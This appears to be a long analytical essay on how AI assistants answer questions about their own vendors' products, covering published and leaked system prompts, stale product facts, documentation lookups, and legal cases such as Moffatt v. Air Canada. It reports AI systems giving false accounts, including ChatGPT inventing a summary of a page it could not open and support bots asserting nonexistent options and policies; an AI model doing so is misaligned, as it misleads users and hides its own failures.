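| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Two more models, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the design tool Claude Design, and a note that users can switch models |
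| 24 July | Opus 5 | The Mythos tier above Opus, the export-control notice, Claude Tag for Slack, and a note on redirected queries |
| 30 October | Opus 5 | Voice mode, Apple CarPlay, Google Workspace, and newer versions of four models |
| 9 November | Opus 5 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The May row comes from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), the Russian edition of that model's prompt page. The April text was also longer than the one before it. Willison (2026) compared it with the Opus 4.6 prompt and found that it added the browsing agent, Claude in Chrome.

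Anthropic tends to leave some parts of the text alone. The April version and the one for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, list the same six features that a user can switch on or off, including web search and memory, and their paragraphs on prices and limits are identical. The September text no longer labels the Chrome, Excel and PowerPoint agents as beta products. It also adds Claude Tag, explains how Fable 5.1 relates to Mythos 5.1, and gives a link for users who want to compare the two.

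Anthropic also shortened the passage on where Claude's product knowledge stops. In April, it wrote that Claude has no access to the documentation and that products "may have changed since this prompt was last edited". In September, it wrote only that "Claude's product knowledge ends here", that Claude can't access the documentation and that details may have changed.

### Prices, limits and instructions

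Anthropic deliberately leaves several kinds of facts out of the system prompt. If a user asks about message limits, Claude's price or how to do something in the app, Claude should say it doesn't know and link to Anthropic's support site. For questions about the API, it should link to the developer documentation.

This rule is sensible for facts that change quickly, because a model with last month's usage limit in its prompt would probably state it as confidently as its own name. The rule is also easier to follow than a general instruction not to guess, which did not stop DeepSeek-V3 from inventing birthdays for Kalai. The model only has to recognise that a question is about a price, not judge how likely it is to be wrong. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes both kinds of instruction. The general one is in its section on the knowledge cutoff, where Anthropic tells Claude to say it doesn't know a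 figure or fact when it has "no real basis" for one.

The disadvantage is that users get no answer to some easy questions. Suppose someone on the Free plan asks Opus 5 whether they can use Fable 5.2. The prompt lists Fable 5.2 as publicly available but does not mention plans. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states in one line that the model is available to Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users. If Opus 5 follows its instructions, it will send the user to the support site, but if it reasons from the words "publicly available", it may tell them they can use the model.

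Since 30 October, Opus 5's system prompt has included the fact that voice mode works in a car through Apple CarPlay. Opus 5 can therefore tell a driver that the feature exists, but Anthropic does not want it to explain the setup.

If the system prompt doesn't cover something, Claude can also suggest asking "the Claude within that product". That helps only if the other Claude has been given more information, which outsiders can't easily check. Willison notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork.

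### "No documentation access"

The September text is contradictory about Claude's access to documentation. Anthropic gives Claude the address of a documentation page about Claude Tag and says it can search that page and "adjacent webpages" when a user wants to know more. In the next paragraph, Anthropic says Claude has "no documentation access". Anthropic kept both statements in the prompt for Opus 5 on 9 November.

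A model could reasonably reconcile the two statements by treating Claude Tag as an exception. It could also follow the second statement and send the user to a website it could have read itself. The worst outcome would be if it followed the first statement in a chat where it couldn't open the page. It might then describe a page it had never read, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did for users of the free chat page in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Such chats may be common, because Anthropic states that it uses the published version in some chats with web search turned off.

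Someone probably added the sentence on Claude Tag to an older text and left the rest as it was. A phrase such as "except for Claude Tag, when search is on" would remove the conflict.

Two other passages don't fit together well:

- In the Opus prompts since May, Claude should answer that it doesn't know when the question is about message limits, prices, in-app instructions "or anything related to Claude or Anthropic". Read literally, that covers the model's own name and every product on the list above it. The April and September texts are clearer, because they limit the rule to "other product questions".
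- Claude should not give instructions for using the app, but it can mention that users switch memory on or off in the conversation or under "settings". A user who asks where to turn memory on is asking for an instruction that the prompt partly contains.

Models probably handle both cases well most of the time, since the intended meaning is fairly obvious. But in each conflict the prompt doesn't settle which sentence takes priority, so the same question could get a useful answer in one chat and only a link in the next.

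### "Very recent" after five months

A system prompt can become inaccurate soon after staff write it. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic's system prompt for Opus 4.8 described it as "the newest Claude model, and the most advanced model publicly available". Keeping that sentence accurate would have taken three edits in five weeks. Both claims became false when Fable 5 came out 12 days later. The second arguably became true again three days after that, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, and stopped being true when access returned on 1 July.

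The archive suggests that edits are often much slower. The Opus 5 prompt dated 24 July lists Fable 5 as the latest Fable model, and the next published version is from 30 October. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the published text for Opus 5 was out of date for 59 days. Fable 5.1's own prompt was correct during that time. Two people using the same app on the same day could have asked which Fable model was newest and got different answers, depending on which model they had selected.

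Prompts for older models can fall further behind. When Willison checked the archive on 2 September, the latest prompt for Haiku 4.5 was from 18 January, 227 days earlier. At least six Claude models had come out since then, starting with Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic may use newer prompts that it does not publish, so these gaps show the age of the public text, which may be older than the prompts in users' chats.

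System prompts updated on the same day can still cover different products. On 9 November Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the prompts for both Opus 5 and Opus 4.7. Of the two, only the Opus 5 prompt mentions Claude Design. A user who asks Opus 4.7 about Claude Design will probably get "I don't know" as the answer.

Staff can also update a name and miss the outdated words around it. Opus 5's prompt has a note about queries that a safety mechanism redirects from a Fable model. In the November edit, Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to this note but left in the remark that the situation is "very recent!", although the redirection had begun with Fable 5 on 9 June, five months earlier.

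The same note quotes a passage from Anthropic's blog post on the launch of Fable 5, which Claude may cite directly. The passage in the prompt names Opus 5 as the model that answers redirected queries, but the original post names Opus 4.8. Staff presumably changed the name to match the current arrangement, which makes the information more useful but the quotation inaccurate. A user who checked Claude's answer against the post could conclude that Claude had made up the quote.

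Words such as "newest", "new" and "very recent" cause many of these problems because they become false as time passes. Dates stay true, so the export-control notice, which gives the day of each event, will still be accurate in 2027.

Anthropic could also add a line to the system prompt giving the date of its last edit. The published prompt includes the current date and a warning that product details may have changed, but not the date of the last edit, so the model can't determine whether its product list is two days or eight months old. With that date, it could answer that Fable 5.2 was the newest Fable model as of 9 November and suggest checking for later releases.

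### The cost of a longer text

Adding more facts would fix some of these gaps, but the model has to process the whole text for every reply. Opus 5's product section is about 700 words, or very roughly 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Build frontier agents on the Claude Platform* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so a text of that length would cost an API customer about 0.8 cents per reply.

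Prompt caching makes this much cheaper. The software stores the model's work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it whenever another request begins with exactly the same text. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, which brings the price down to 0.02 cents. A million replies would then cost $200 instead of $8,000. (Storing the text costs slightly more than ordinary input, at $10 per million tokens, and Anthropic's own costs are presumably below what it charges.)

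Caching works only up to the first difference between two prompts, so anything that varies belongs near the end. Willison points out that the current date appears only a few lines from the end of the Fable 5.1 prompt. A vendor could put the user's plan and region there too. This would cost very little and help the model with many availability questions that it can't answer from a prompt shared by all users.

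The product section is cheap at its present length, and Anthropic could easily afford to double it. But if a vendor put a whole help centre into the prompt, say 300 articles of 1,000 tokens each, every reply from Fable 5.2 would cost 6 cents in cached input, or $2.40 without caching, even when the user only asked for a recipe.

A long prompt may also make replies worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar as saying that the company's newest models "want a smaller system prompt" and reports his view that examples tend to constrain them. This applies less to product facts than to rules and examples, because a more capable model may need fewer instructions on how to write code but still can't work out the name of a product that launched after its training.

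### Chats and apps that never get the text

Anthropic's updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, so a company that builds on Claude has to write its own product facts. Copying Anthropic's published section would be a mistake, because it describes the user as being in Anthropic's own "web-based, mobile, or desktop chat interface" and able to switch on memory and past-chat search. In a bank's support app, both details would probably be false, and customers would look for settings that don't exist.

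Even in Claude's own apps, the published system prompt covers only some chats. Anthropic writes that chats with web search turned on use other versions, which it does not publish. Those versions may have better product facts or different rules about documentation, so the contradictions and delays described above are certain only for the published version. However, Anthropic left "very recent" in that version for more than three months, so it may well have left it in others.

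### How xAI's prompts for Grok compare

xAI, whose GitHub page now uses the name SpaceXAI, also publishes prompts for its Grok assistant and for the bot that answers users on X. Its prompt for Grok 4 contains a product section similar to Anthropic's. An earlier prompt, for Grok 3, is known from a copy that a GitHub user posted: phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, recorded a text that includes instructions for using the app.

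| Subject | Claude Opus 5, November 2026 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and usage limits | Claude should say it doesn't know and give a link | Grok 4 has no knowledge of them, should give a link and should not make anything up |
| Which plans include a model | Not in the text | Grok 4 is only for SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers |
| Steps inside the app | Claude should not give them | Grok 3 can tell users which icon to click to make it forget a chat |
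| Products missing from the list | Details may have changed, so check the website | Grok 4's text states that xAI has no other products |

Both companies leave prices out of their system prompts, though not for lack of space. xAI's current prices, $8 a month for Plus and $30 for Premium, would fit on one line. But xAI warns that prices may change, and a wrong price could cause more trouble than a link, especially if a customer relied on it.

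xAI gave Grok more to work with on the other subjects, which makes its answers more useful when the text is current and more harmful when it is not. A user who wants Grok to forget a private conversation gets directions straight away. If xAI moves the icon and nobody edits the prompt, the same user may click on something else and believe that the chat is gone.

The claim that xAI has no other products is the riskiest line in the table, because a single launch makes it false. xAI's current product list includes Grok Bot and a coding agent called Grok Build. If the old sentence were still in the system prompt, it would steer the model toward denying that they exist. Anthropic's wording is safer because it steers the model toward answering "I don't know" about any product that staff have not added yet.

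xAI's published prompts may also differ from the ones that Grok reads. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that this line did not appear anywhere in the published history. He attributed such gaps to xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand, and suggested that it publish new prompts automatically.

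That month xAI also added a rule for questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, because Grok had been answering a question about its surname with "Hitler". In the rule, which Willison reproduces, xAI tells Grok that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" on these questions and that it should avoid searching for answers to them.

The rule makes sense for a surname, since Grok has none and a search could only turn up jokes and rumours. It is less suitable for product questions. Whether Grok remembers past chats is a question about its behaviour, and the best source is xAI's own website. Under the rule, Grok should distrust only third-party sources, but the last sentence discourages all searching, so Grok might answer from memory when a search would have found the correct page.

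## Looking up the vendor's own documentation

With a search tool, a model can read the current version of the vendor's help page when a user asks a question. Staff do not have to predict the question, as they do when they write a system prompt, and the model reads the page only in chats that need it. But a lookup takes several steps, and each can go wrong.

### From the question to the link

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a subscriber to Pro 200, ChatGPT's $200 plan, asks whether the plan includes Ultrafast, a faster mode that uses up a plan's allowance more quickly. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Pro 200 includes Ultrafast for only one model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and only in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

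The model first has to recognise that it should search, which in practice means writing a search request instead of a reply. A question that names a subscription plan is an obvious candidate for a search. "Can you go any faster?" can also be about a product feature, but it looks like a complaint about the last answer. A model may also skip the search because it already has a plausible answer from its training.

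Search results depend on the wording of the query. If the user asks about "turbo mode" and the model searches for that phrase, the results may be forum posts about something else.

Next, the model has to choose a page from the search results, which may include news articles, old copies of the help page, and pages about other companies' products. In *Google AI’s Most Deranged Bug Yet*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the AI in Google Search called itself ChatGPT and put OpenAI's help page in its answer. Perhaps a search for information about "this assistant" returned OpenAI's page and the model assumed it was about itself. But this is one user's report, and the cause is unknown.

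The model then has to read enough of the page. The first paragraph of OpenAI's article mentions Ultrafast only in connection with the $500 plan. A model that saw only those lines in its search results could easily tell the Pro 200 subscriber that they don't have Ultrafast. The correct answer is in a table further down the page.

Sometimes the model cannot open the page. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes a 2024 case in which the editor of The Verge gave ChatGPT a link to one of his articles. The Verge blocked ChatGPT's browsing tool, and ChatGPT made up a summary instead of reporting that it couldn't read the page.

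Finally, the model has to write an answer that includes the page's conditions and links to the page. "Yes, Pro 200 includes Ultrafast" omits the conditions and would disappoint someone who wanted it for ordinary chats. The link lets the user check the conditions, but it also makes an answer based on a misreading look better supported than it is.

### Four steps at 95 percent

Small error rates add up over a process like this. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the four steps before the answer (recognising, searching, choosing and reading) each go right 95% of the time, and that they are independent. The chance that all four go right is

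0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

so the lookup fails for almost one question in five. Making one step perfect raises the total only to 86%. Getting every step to 99% raises it to 96%.

In practice, the steps are not independent. A feature with an odd name is harder both to search for and to spot on the page, so failures tend to fall on the same questions. A model can also search again when the first results are poor. Both effects would raise the total above 81%. A failed lookup does not have to produce a false answer, because the assistant can report the failure instead. If it did so half the time, about 9% of questions would get a false answer, down from 19%.

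Google's coding test gives a rough idea of how much current information can help a model that gets it. With that information, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 4 of the 117 requests, down from 84 without it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose training had covered more of the current software, improved much less. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how outdated the model's knowledge is.

There are good reasons not to expect the same gains for questions about plans and menus. Every request in Google's test needed the new information, so the test does not show whether a model can identify which questions need a lookup. Many help pages also give answers that hold only for some readers, whereas a program either uses the current SDK or doesn't.

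### Anthropic's instructions with and without search

In Anthropic's published prompts, which are for chats with web search turned off, Claude is told that it has no access to documentation and should send users to the support site. When search is on, Claude may be told nearly the opposite.

The evidence for this comes from unofficial copies. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* (2026) reproduces what it presents as a leaked prompt from 17 April. Under this prompt, Claude must tell the user that it needs to search for the latest information, then search Anthropic's documentation and support sites before answering. The rule covers product launches, message limits, the API and steps inside an app. The published prompt has Claude say it doesn't know when asked about nearly the same subjects. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* contains a shorter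 version of the rule, dated June.

The April copy also has a new section, placed before the product facts, that instructs Claude to search before answering every factual question about the present-day world. It uses the price of a product as an example and adds that Claude's confidence "is not an excuse to skip search". This instruction addresses the recognition step, where a model that already has an answer fails to recognize that it should search.

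These copies are probably close to real prompts, but Anthropic has not confirmed them. The April copy's section on finding deferred tools closely matches the one Anthropic published in November. But the April copy leaves out the PowerPoint agent, which Anthropic's official prompt from the day before includes. The two may be different versions, or the copy may contain a mistake.

Anthropic's official prompts contain narrower instructions to search. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to check for newer information about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it can search, and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's site. The most detailed instruction covers doses of children's medicine. Claude should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, and if it can't, it should not give "a number from memory". The same rule would work for message limits, though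 they are much less important than doses.

*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares unofficial copies of the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which differ on how many searches Claude should make. The older prompt set one tool call for a single fact, three to five for medium tasks and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one asks for as many as Claude needs "to answer well, and no more". Breunig suggests that the older models may have followed the numbers too literally.

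The looser rule suits product questions better. Even a question about a single fact, such as "How much usage does Pro 200 include?", can require more than one page. OpenAI's article on the Pro plans gives no figure and refers readers to the pricing page for a comparison. A model that stopped at the article would have to leave the number out or guess it.

### Manuals built into coding tools

Coding assistants are further along. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, all have a built-in way to consult their own manuals.

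In November 2025 Willison noticed that Claude Code looked up its own documentation "any time you ask it questions about itself". When he asked why a hook (a script that should run automatically) had not run, it fetched a map of the documentation. Claude Code now also has a helper agent, claude-code-guide, which Anthropic says Claude uses for questions about Claude Code's features. The helper runs on Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, and is available by default in interactive sessions.

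Anthropic has also made the right page easier to find. *Common workflows*, like other pages of the Claude Code manual, opens with the address of a complete index and advice to use it before exploring further. Anthropic's map of the manual lists the headings within each page, including "Ask Claude about its capabilities". A model that reads the map can go directly to the right page without relying on a search engine.

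Codex looks up OpenAI's documentation using a skill, a set of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for it. According to a third-party copy, the skill covers questions about Codex itself and about building with OpenAI's products. In it, OpenAI tells Codex to start with a tool that searches the developer documentation and to search official websites only if that fails. In another copy, apparently of a later version, OpenAI adds that if one search does not establish the answer, Codex should try another official site and "actually open or fetch the result". That instruction would prevent Codex from answering from the first few lines of a search result.

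The skill works only if Codex loads it. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* says that a user can name a skill, or Codex can choose one when the task matches the skill's description. OpenAI therefore advises writers to put the main use and the trigger words first, in case the software shortens the description. A user who asks "why does this thing keep asking me for permission?" is asking about Codex without using its name or any obvious trigger word, so the match is less certain.

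Gemini CLI has a tool that lists the files in its manual and returns the one the model requests. *Internal documentation tool (`get_internal_docs`)* describes the typical case as one where the assistant is "unsure how a feature works". The design's weak point is that this condition doesn't prompt a lookup when the model is confidently wrong about a command. Claude Code's trigger for looking up documentation is safer because it depends on the subject of the question, not on the model's confidence.

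Looking up the vendor's documentation is in some ways easier for coding tools than for chat apps. Coding tools can already open files and fetch web pages, so they need little extra software to read a manual, and the manual is mostly plain text, which models read easily. A chat app's help centre covers several plans and devices, and many of the questions users ask are about their own accounts.

### OpenAI's support bot and the bug-report option

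A lookup seems most necessary in customer support, but in October 2025 OpenAI's own support bot sent a customer to an option that did not exist. The customer, journalist Tiernan Ray, had a problem with ChatGPT and wrote about it for the technology site ZDNET. *OpenAI’s personal assist bot has no thought how ChatGPT works*, a reworded repost of his article, gives the sequence of events.

Ray described the problem to the support bot, which told him to report the bug from inside the ChatGPT app. He couldn't find an option to do that, and when he objected, the bot admitted the mistake. He then emailed OpenAI's support address and got a series of automated replies with the same advice. They added that the option was usually in an account or help menu, and that using it would give developers the logs and could speed up a fix. When Ray objected again, an automated reply said he was right. OpenAI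 eventually confirmed that there was no such reporting portal.

It is not known which model wrote these replies, or whether the bot searched OpenAI's help centre. If it did not, it could have based its answer on other apps, many of which have a "report a problem" item in roughly that place. The word "usually" also suggests that it did not search, because a bot working from a current description of the menu could have given the exact location, although menus do differ between devices.

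If the bot did search, it may have found no answer. Help centres describe the features that exist and rarely list the ones that don't, so a search for "report a bug" would return the most closely related pages. The model would then have to infer that the option doesn't exist because no page mentions it, even though the user's question and the design of other apps both suggest that it does. A vendor can easily fix this by adding a sentence to the help page, such as "There is no bug-report form in the app; use the support chat."

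The email replies may have made the false answer more convincing, since it seemed to come from two sources. But if both channels run on the same model or instructions, the second answer adds almost no evidence. The bot's concessions are also weak evidence, because models often agree with a user who objects. The email replies repeated the claim even after the first concession.

A new OpenAI support chat still begins with a virtual assistant, and a human may join if the assistant can't solve the problem, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*. OpenAI approved Albumentations (2026), an open-source software project, by email for six months of ChatGPT Pro, but the activation page rejected the offer as unavailable for the project's plan. No help page could have settled which message was right. The project's author found no way to open a support ticket for this and tried several other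 channels before OpenAI opened a case.

### Which Pro 200 subscribers kept their allowance

Even a perfect lookup may not answer a question that depends on the user's account. For example, OpenAI reopened the Pro 200 plan on 29 September 2026 with a lower usage allowance.

According to the version of OpenAI's article from that period, customers could keep the old, higher allowance until 29 October if they had an active Pro 200 subscription at any point between 22 September and 10 a.m. Pacific Time on 29 September. Customers who had left and come back also qualified if they used the same account and had been active during that week. Customers who cancelled kept their subscription until the end of the period they had paid for.

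Suppose four customers with active Pro 200 subscriptions asked ChatGPT about their allowance on 10 October.

| Invented customer | Allowance on 10 October |
|---|---|
| Subscribed since June without a break | Higher |
| Cancelled on 15 September, access ended on 25 September, subscribed again on 3 October | Higher |
| The same dates, but subscribed again on a new account | Lower |
| Cancelled on 15 September, access ended on 20 September, subscribed again on 3 October | Lower |

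The last three could all truthfully write, "I cancelled on 15 September and came back in October." Even an assistant that had found the right page and fully understood it would need to know when the old subscription ended and which account it belonged to before it could answer them.

Without that information, the assistant's best reply is to state the condition, ask when access ended and whether the customer is using the same account, and link to the article. With access to the subscription record, it could answer in one line. The worst of the three replies would be to assume the more common case and leave out the condition, because that answer would be right often enough for people to trust it.

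OpenAI later cancelled the reduction and rewrote the article. This makes choosing a page harder, because copies of the three versions contain different answers to the same questions.

| Version of the article | Allowance for the work and coding tools on Pro 200 | Ultrafast on Pro 200 | Label on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 29 September | Depends on the customer's subscription dates | No | "Updated: 2 days ago" |
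| Mid-November | The same for every subscriber | No | "Updated: 13 days ago" |
| End of November | The same for every subscriber | Only for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex | "Updated: 3 days ago" |

The labels make this worse because "2 days ago" was correct when someone opened the page but stays unchanged in a stored copy. A model that compared the three labels would conclude that the oldest version was the newest. The mid-November version, which OpenAI published after the cancellation, is the most likely to mislead a careful reader because it is right about the allowance and wrong only about Ultrafast. Printing the full date of each update would let a model put the copies in the right order.

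Some account questions remained after the rules became simpler. According to OpenAI's current article, when a customer moves from Pro 200 to Pro 100 in the middle of a weekly usage period, their usage so far counts against the smaller allowance. In OpenAI's example, a customer who has used 80 units and moves to a limit of 60 has nothing left. An assistant would therefore need to know how much a customer has used this week to tell them whether they can safely switch today.

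A user's account can also seem to contradict the help page. In *Paid for Pro Again*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user bought Pro again after the plan lapsed, but the Pro Extended option stayed locked with a message that the limit would reset on 17 June 2026. The user pointed to help text stating that new limits apply immediately after an upgrade. An assistant that quoted this text accurately would have told the user that the option should already be working. In *Pro renewal should warn users that usage allowance does not reset immediately*, other customers described similar waits. A reply there, apparently from OpenAI's staff, asked them to send support the times of their plan change and usage reset, which an assistant would also need.

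### Settings and staged rollouts

The answer can also depend on the user's own settings. When Anthropic changed Claude's memory in August 2026, it announced that subjects such as health and beliefs would stay out of memory unless the user turned on a setting to include them. Someone who asks whether Claude will remember their diagnosis can learn the default from the release notes, but they have to check the setting to know whether the default still applies to them.

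Staged rollouts cause the same difficulty even when the user hasn't changed anything. Suppose a new feature has reached 30% of accounts and the help page describes it correctly. If the assistant tells everyone that they have the feature, it is wrong for 70% of them, and if it tells everyone to wait, it is wrong for the other 30%. It is better for the assistant to say that the vendor is still releasing the feature and where the button will appear. That is accurate for everyone, though users must check whether they have it.

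The vendor could take that step itself. Its software must already record which accounts have the feature, because the app uses that record to decide whether to show the button. If the vendor put the user's record in the model's context, or let the model look it up with a tool, the model could tell the user whether they have the feature instead of saying "it may not have reached you yet". The model would then be reading personal account data, so the vendor would have to limit the tool to the signed-in user's record.

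## Should labs require a lookup for questions about themselves?

A lab could require its assistant to read the vendor's documentation before answering any question about itself or the vendor's products. OpenAI may already have tried this. God of Prompt's *ChatGPT System Prompt* (2025), an unconfirmed copy of a prompt from August 2025, requires ChatGPT to give its name as GPT-5 and to check "an up-to-date web source" before answering other questions about OpenAI.

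The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. Facts about a vendor's products change faster than the vendor retrains its models.
2. The vendor publishes the current answers.
3. A lookup costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. The assistant will report accurately what it finds.

The premises hold fairly well for questions about features, prices and data handling, but they fail for questions about which model is responding, what works in the current session and why something just happened, because the documentation seldom contains the answer.

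### How fast the facts change

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models five times between 3 and 18 March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It updated GPT-5.3 Instant twice, introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini, and retired the GPT-5.1 models.

A model could still go out of date between releases even if OpenAI revised it every couple of weeks, as the two updates suggest it can, and added the latest product facts each time. A model with all the facts of 16 March would have been out of date on the 18th, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI could include planned launches in advance, but its plans change. It announced a lower allowance for the Pro 200 plan in September and cancelled the reduction a month later.

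### What the vendor's pages leave out

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its Standard and Light settings and, by mistake, on its Extended setting. OpenAI first mentioned this in its model release notes on 4 February. If a user had asked in late January whether Extended thinking had become shorter, a model that searched those notes would have found no mention of the change and might have answered that it hadn't.

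Documentation also can't show which users have a feature during a staged rollout. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it warned that availability might vary and told users of related models to check the model picker, the menu for choosing a model.

These gaps also affect the alternatives, since staff who haven't noticed a mistake can't mention it in a system prompt or a training set either. The rule is justified as long as the documentation is more current than what the model would otherwise use. When a search finds nothing, the assistant should give the true answer, "OpenAI's notes don't mention a change", rather than "there was no change".

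A more serious objection is that vendor pages are partly marketing, but so are system prompts. For example, Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.1 "the most intelligent generally available model" in its system prompt without citing a test, and OpenAI and Google would presumably disagree.

The objection applies more to judgements than to facts. Anthropic's pricing page is the best source on what Claude costs, even though Anthropic wrote it to sell Claude, but it is a poor source on whether Claude is better than ChatGPT. For comparisons, the assistant should also look for independent tests and attribute the vendor's opinion to the vendor.

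### What a lookup costs

Let c be the cost of a lookup, e₀ the error rate without it and e₁ the error rate with it. If an error costs L on average, the lookup is worth making when

(e₀ − e₁) × L > c

Suppose a lookup requires the model to read 3,000 tokens of documentation. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, this costs 2.4 cents. If the user also waits ten seconds and values their time at $20 an hour, the wait costs another 5.6 cents, for a total of 8 cents. If the lookup cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%, it pays for itself whenever an error costs more than 40 cents, or 72 seconds of the user's time. Searching for a menu item that doesn't exist can easily take longer.

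The error rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If a lookup only cut errors from 3% to 2%, an error would have to cost more than $8 to justify it. A lookup would still make sense for someone about to buy a $200 plan, but not for someone looking for the dark mode setting.

The vendor pays for the tokens used in a lookup, while an error mostly harms the user. A vendor that considered only its own interests would therefore have its model look things up too rarely, which is a good reason to require lookups.

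Requiring a lookup can't help on surfaces without a search tool. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that ChatGPT's search tools are on by default for all models, but through the API the developer decides whether to enable search. Without search, the assistant should link to the right page and say that it can't check the answer itself.

### Whether the assistant reports the page correctly

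This is the weakest premise, because a lookup can go wrong at several steps. But the vendor can easily measure the problem, because it already has the right answers. Each month it could ask the assistant 200 questions from the help centre, with search on and off, and have staff grade the replies. That is enough to distinguish a 30% error rate from a 10% one, but not 3% from 2%. If lookups made answers on some subject worse, the vendor could rewrite the pages or drop the requirement for that subject.

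### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt did not read that page. Moffatt flew both ways at full price and then applied for the reduced fare. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

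In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia. Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, which a customer has to prove in five parts:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
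- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on it.
- The customer suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

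Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But a lookup could prevent this kind of error, because the correct rule was on the page the chatbot linked to.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. In an email thread among lawyers that includes Daly (2024), Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could do so. Another participant in the thread doubted that they would be enforceable against a consumer.

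Rivers also doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot could be wrong, whereas vendors of general assistants do warn their users. OpenAI advises people to use ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* tells users not to rely on Claude as "a singular source of truth".

Suppose a customer bought the Pro 200 plan because ChatGPT wrongly told them it included Ultrafast in ordinary chats. Under the same test, OpenAI's disclaimer would help it argue that the customer should not have relied on the answer. The customer could reply that OpenAI was negligent because the right answer was on its own website and ChatGPT could have searched for it.

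If ChatGPT instead gave someone the wrong rule about Air Canada's fares, OpenAI would be in a stronger position, since it neither sells the tickets nor sets the rules. The same disclaimer seems a much better defence in that case. This analogy rests on one Canadian decision, and courts elsewhere may apply different tests.

### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot, which said the logouts were expected under a new login policy that did not in fact exist. eWeek quotes one such email, which described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

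*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions as the story spread among developers. Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He attributed the logouts to a bug in how the software managed sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which relays a report from The Register.

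The number of cancellations is unknown, and some people were angry for another reason. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot. But the case shows that a false statement about a product can drive customers away as well as inconvenience them.

A lookup might not have prevented this error. The users wanted to know why they had been logged out, and no help page could have described a bug the company had not yet identified. A page stating that customers could use several devices might have stopped the bot from inventing a limit, but it would not have explained the logouts. The best answer would have been "I don't know why this is happening", followed by a transfer to a human.

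### Does a vendor owe more accuracy about itself?

There are good reasons to expect more from a vendor when its assistant answers questions about the vendor's own product than when it answers questions about medieval history, where few people think the vendor owes them compensation for errors. The vendor sets the prices and designs the menus, so it can always find out what is true, and it makes money when a customer buys something because of an answer.

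Users may also assume that the assistant has looked up its answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study by Brachman and colleagues in which users of an AI assistant expected its responses to come from retrieved information rather than training data. Someone who believes this would naturally take ChatGPT's answer about a plan as OpenAI's answer.

The profit motive could also make vendors slower to fix errors that may gain them sales than errors that may lose them, even if they have no wish to mislead anyone. For example, a vendor might take longer to fix an assistant that wrongly says a more expensive plan includes a feature than one that wrongly denies it. The known incidents don't show this pattern, though. Replit's agent, OpenAI's support bot and Cursor's Sam all made their own companies look worse.

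A vendor's warning to check the assistant's answers is reasonable when search is off, but it is a weak argument against a higher standard when search is on. Unlike a claim about medieval history, which users would check against a source the vendor doesn't control, a price is listed on the vendor's own website, which the assistant could often have read for them.

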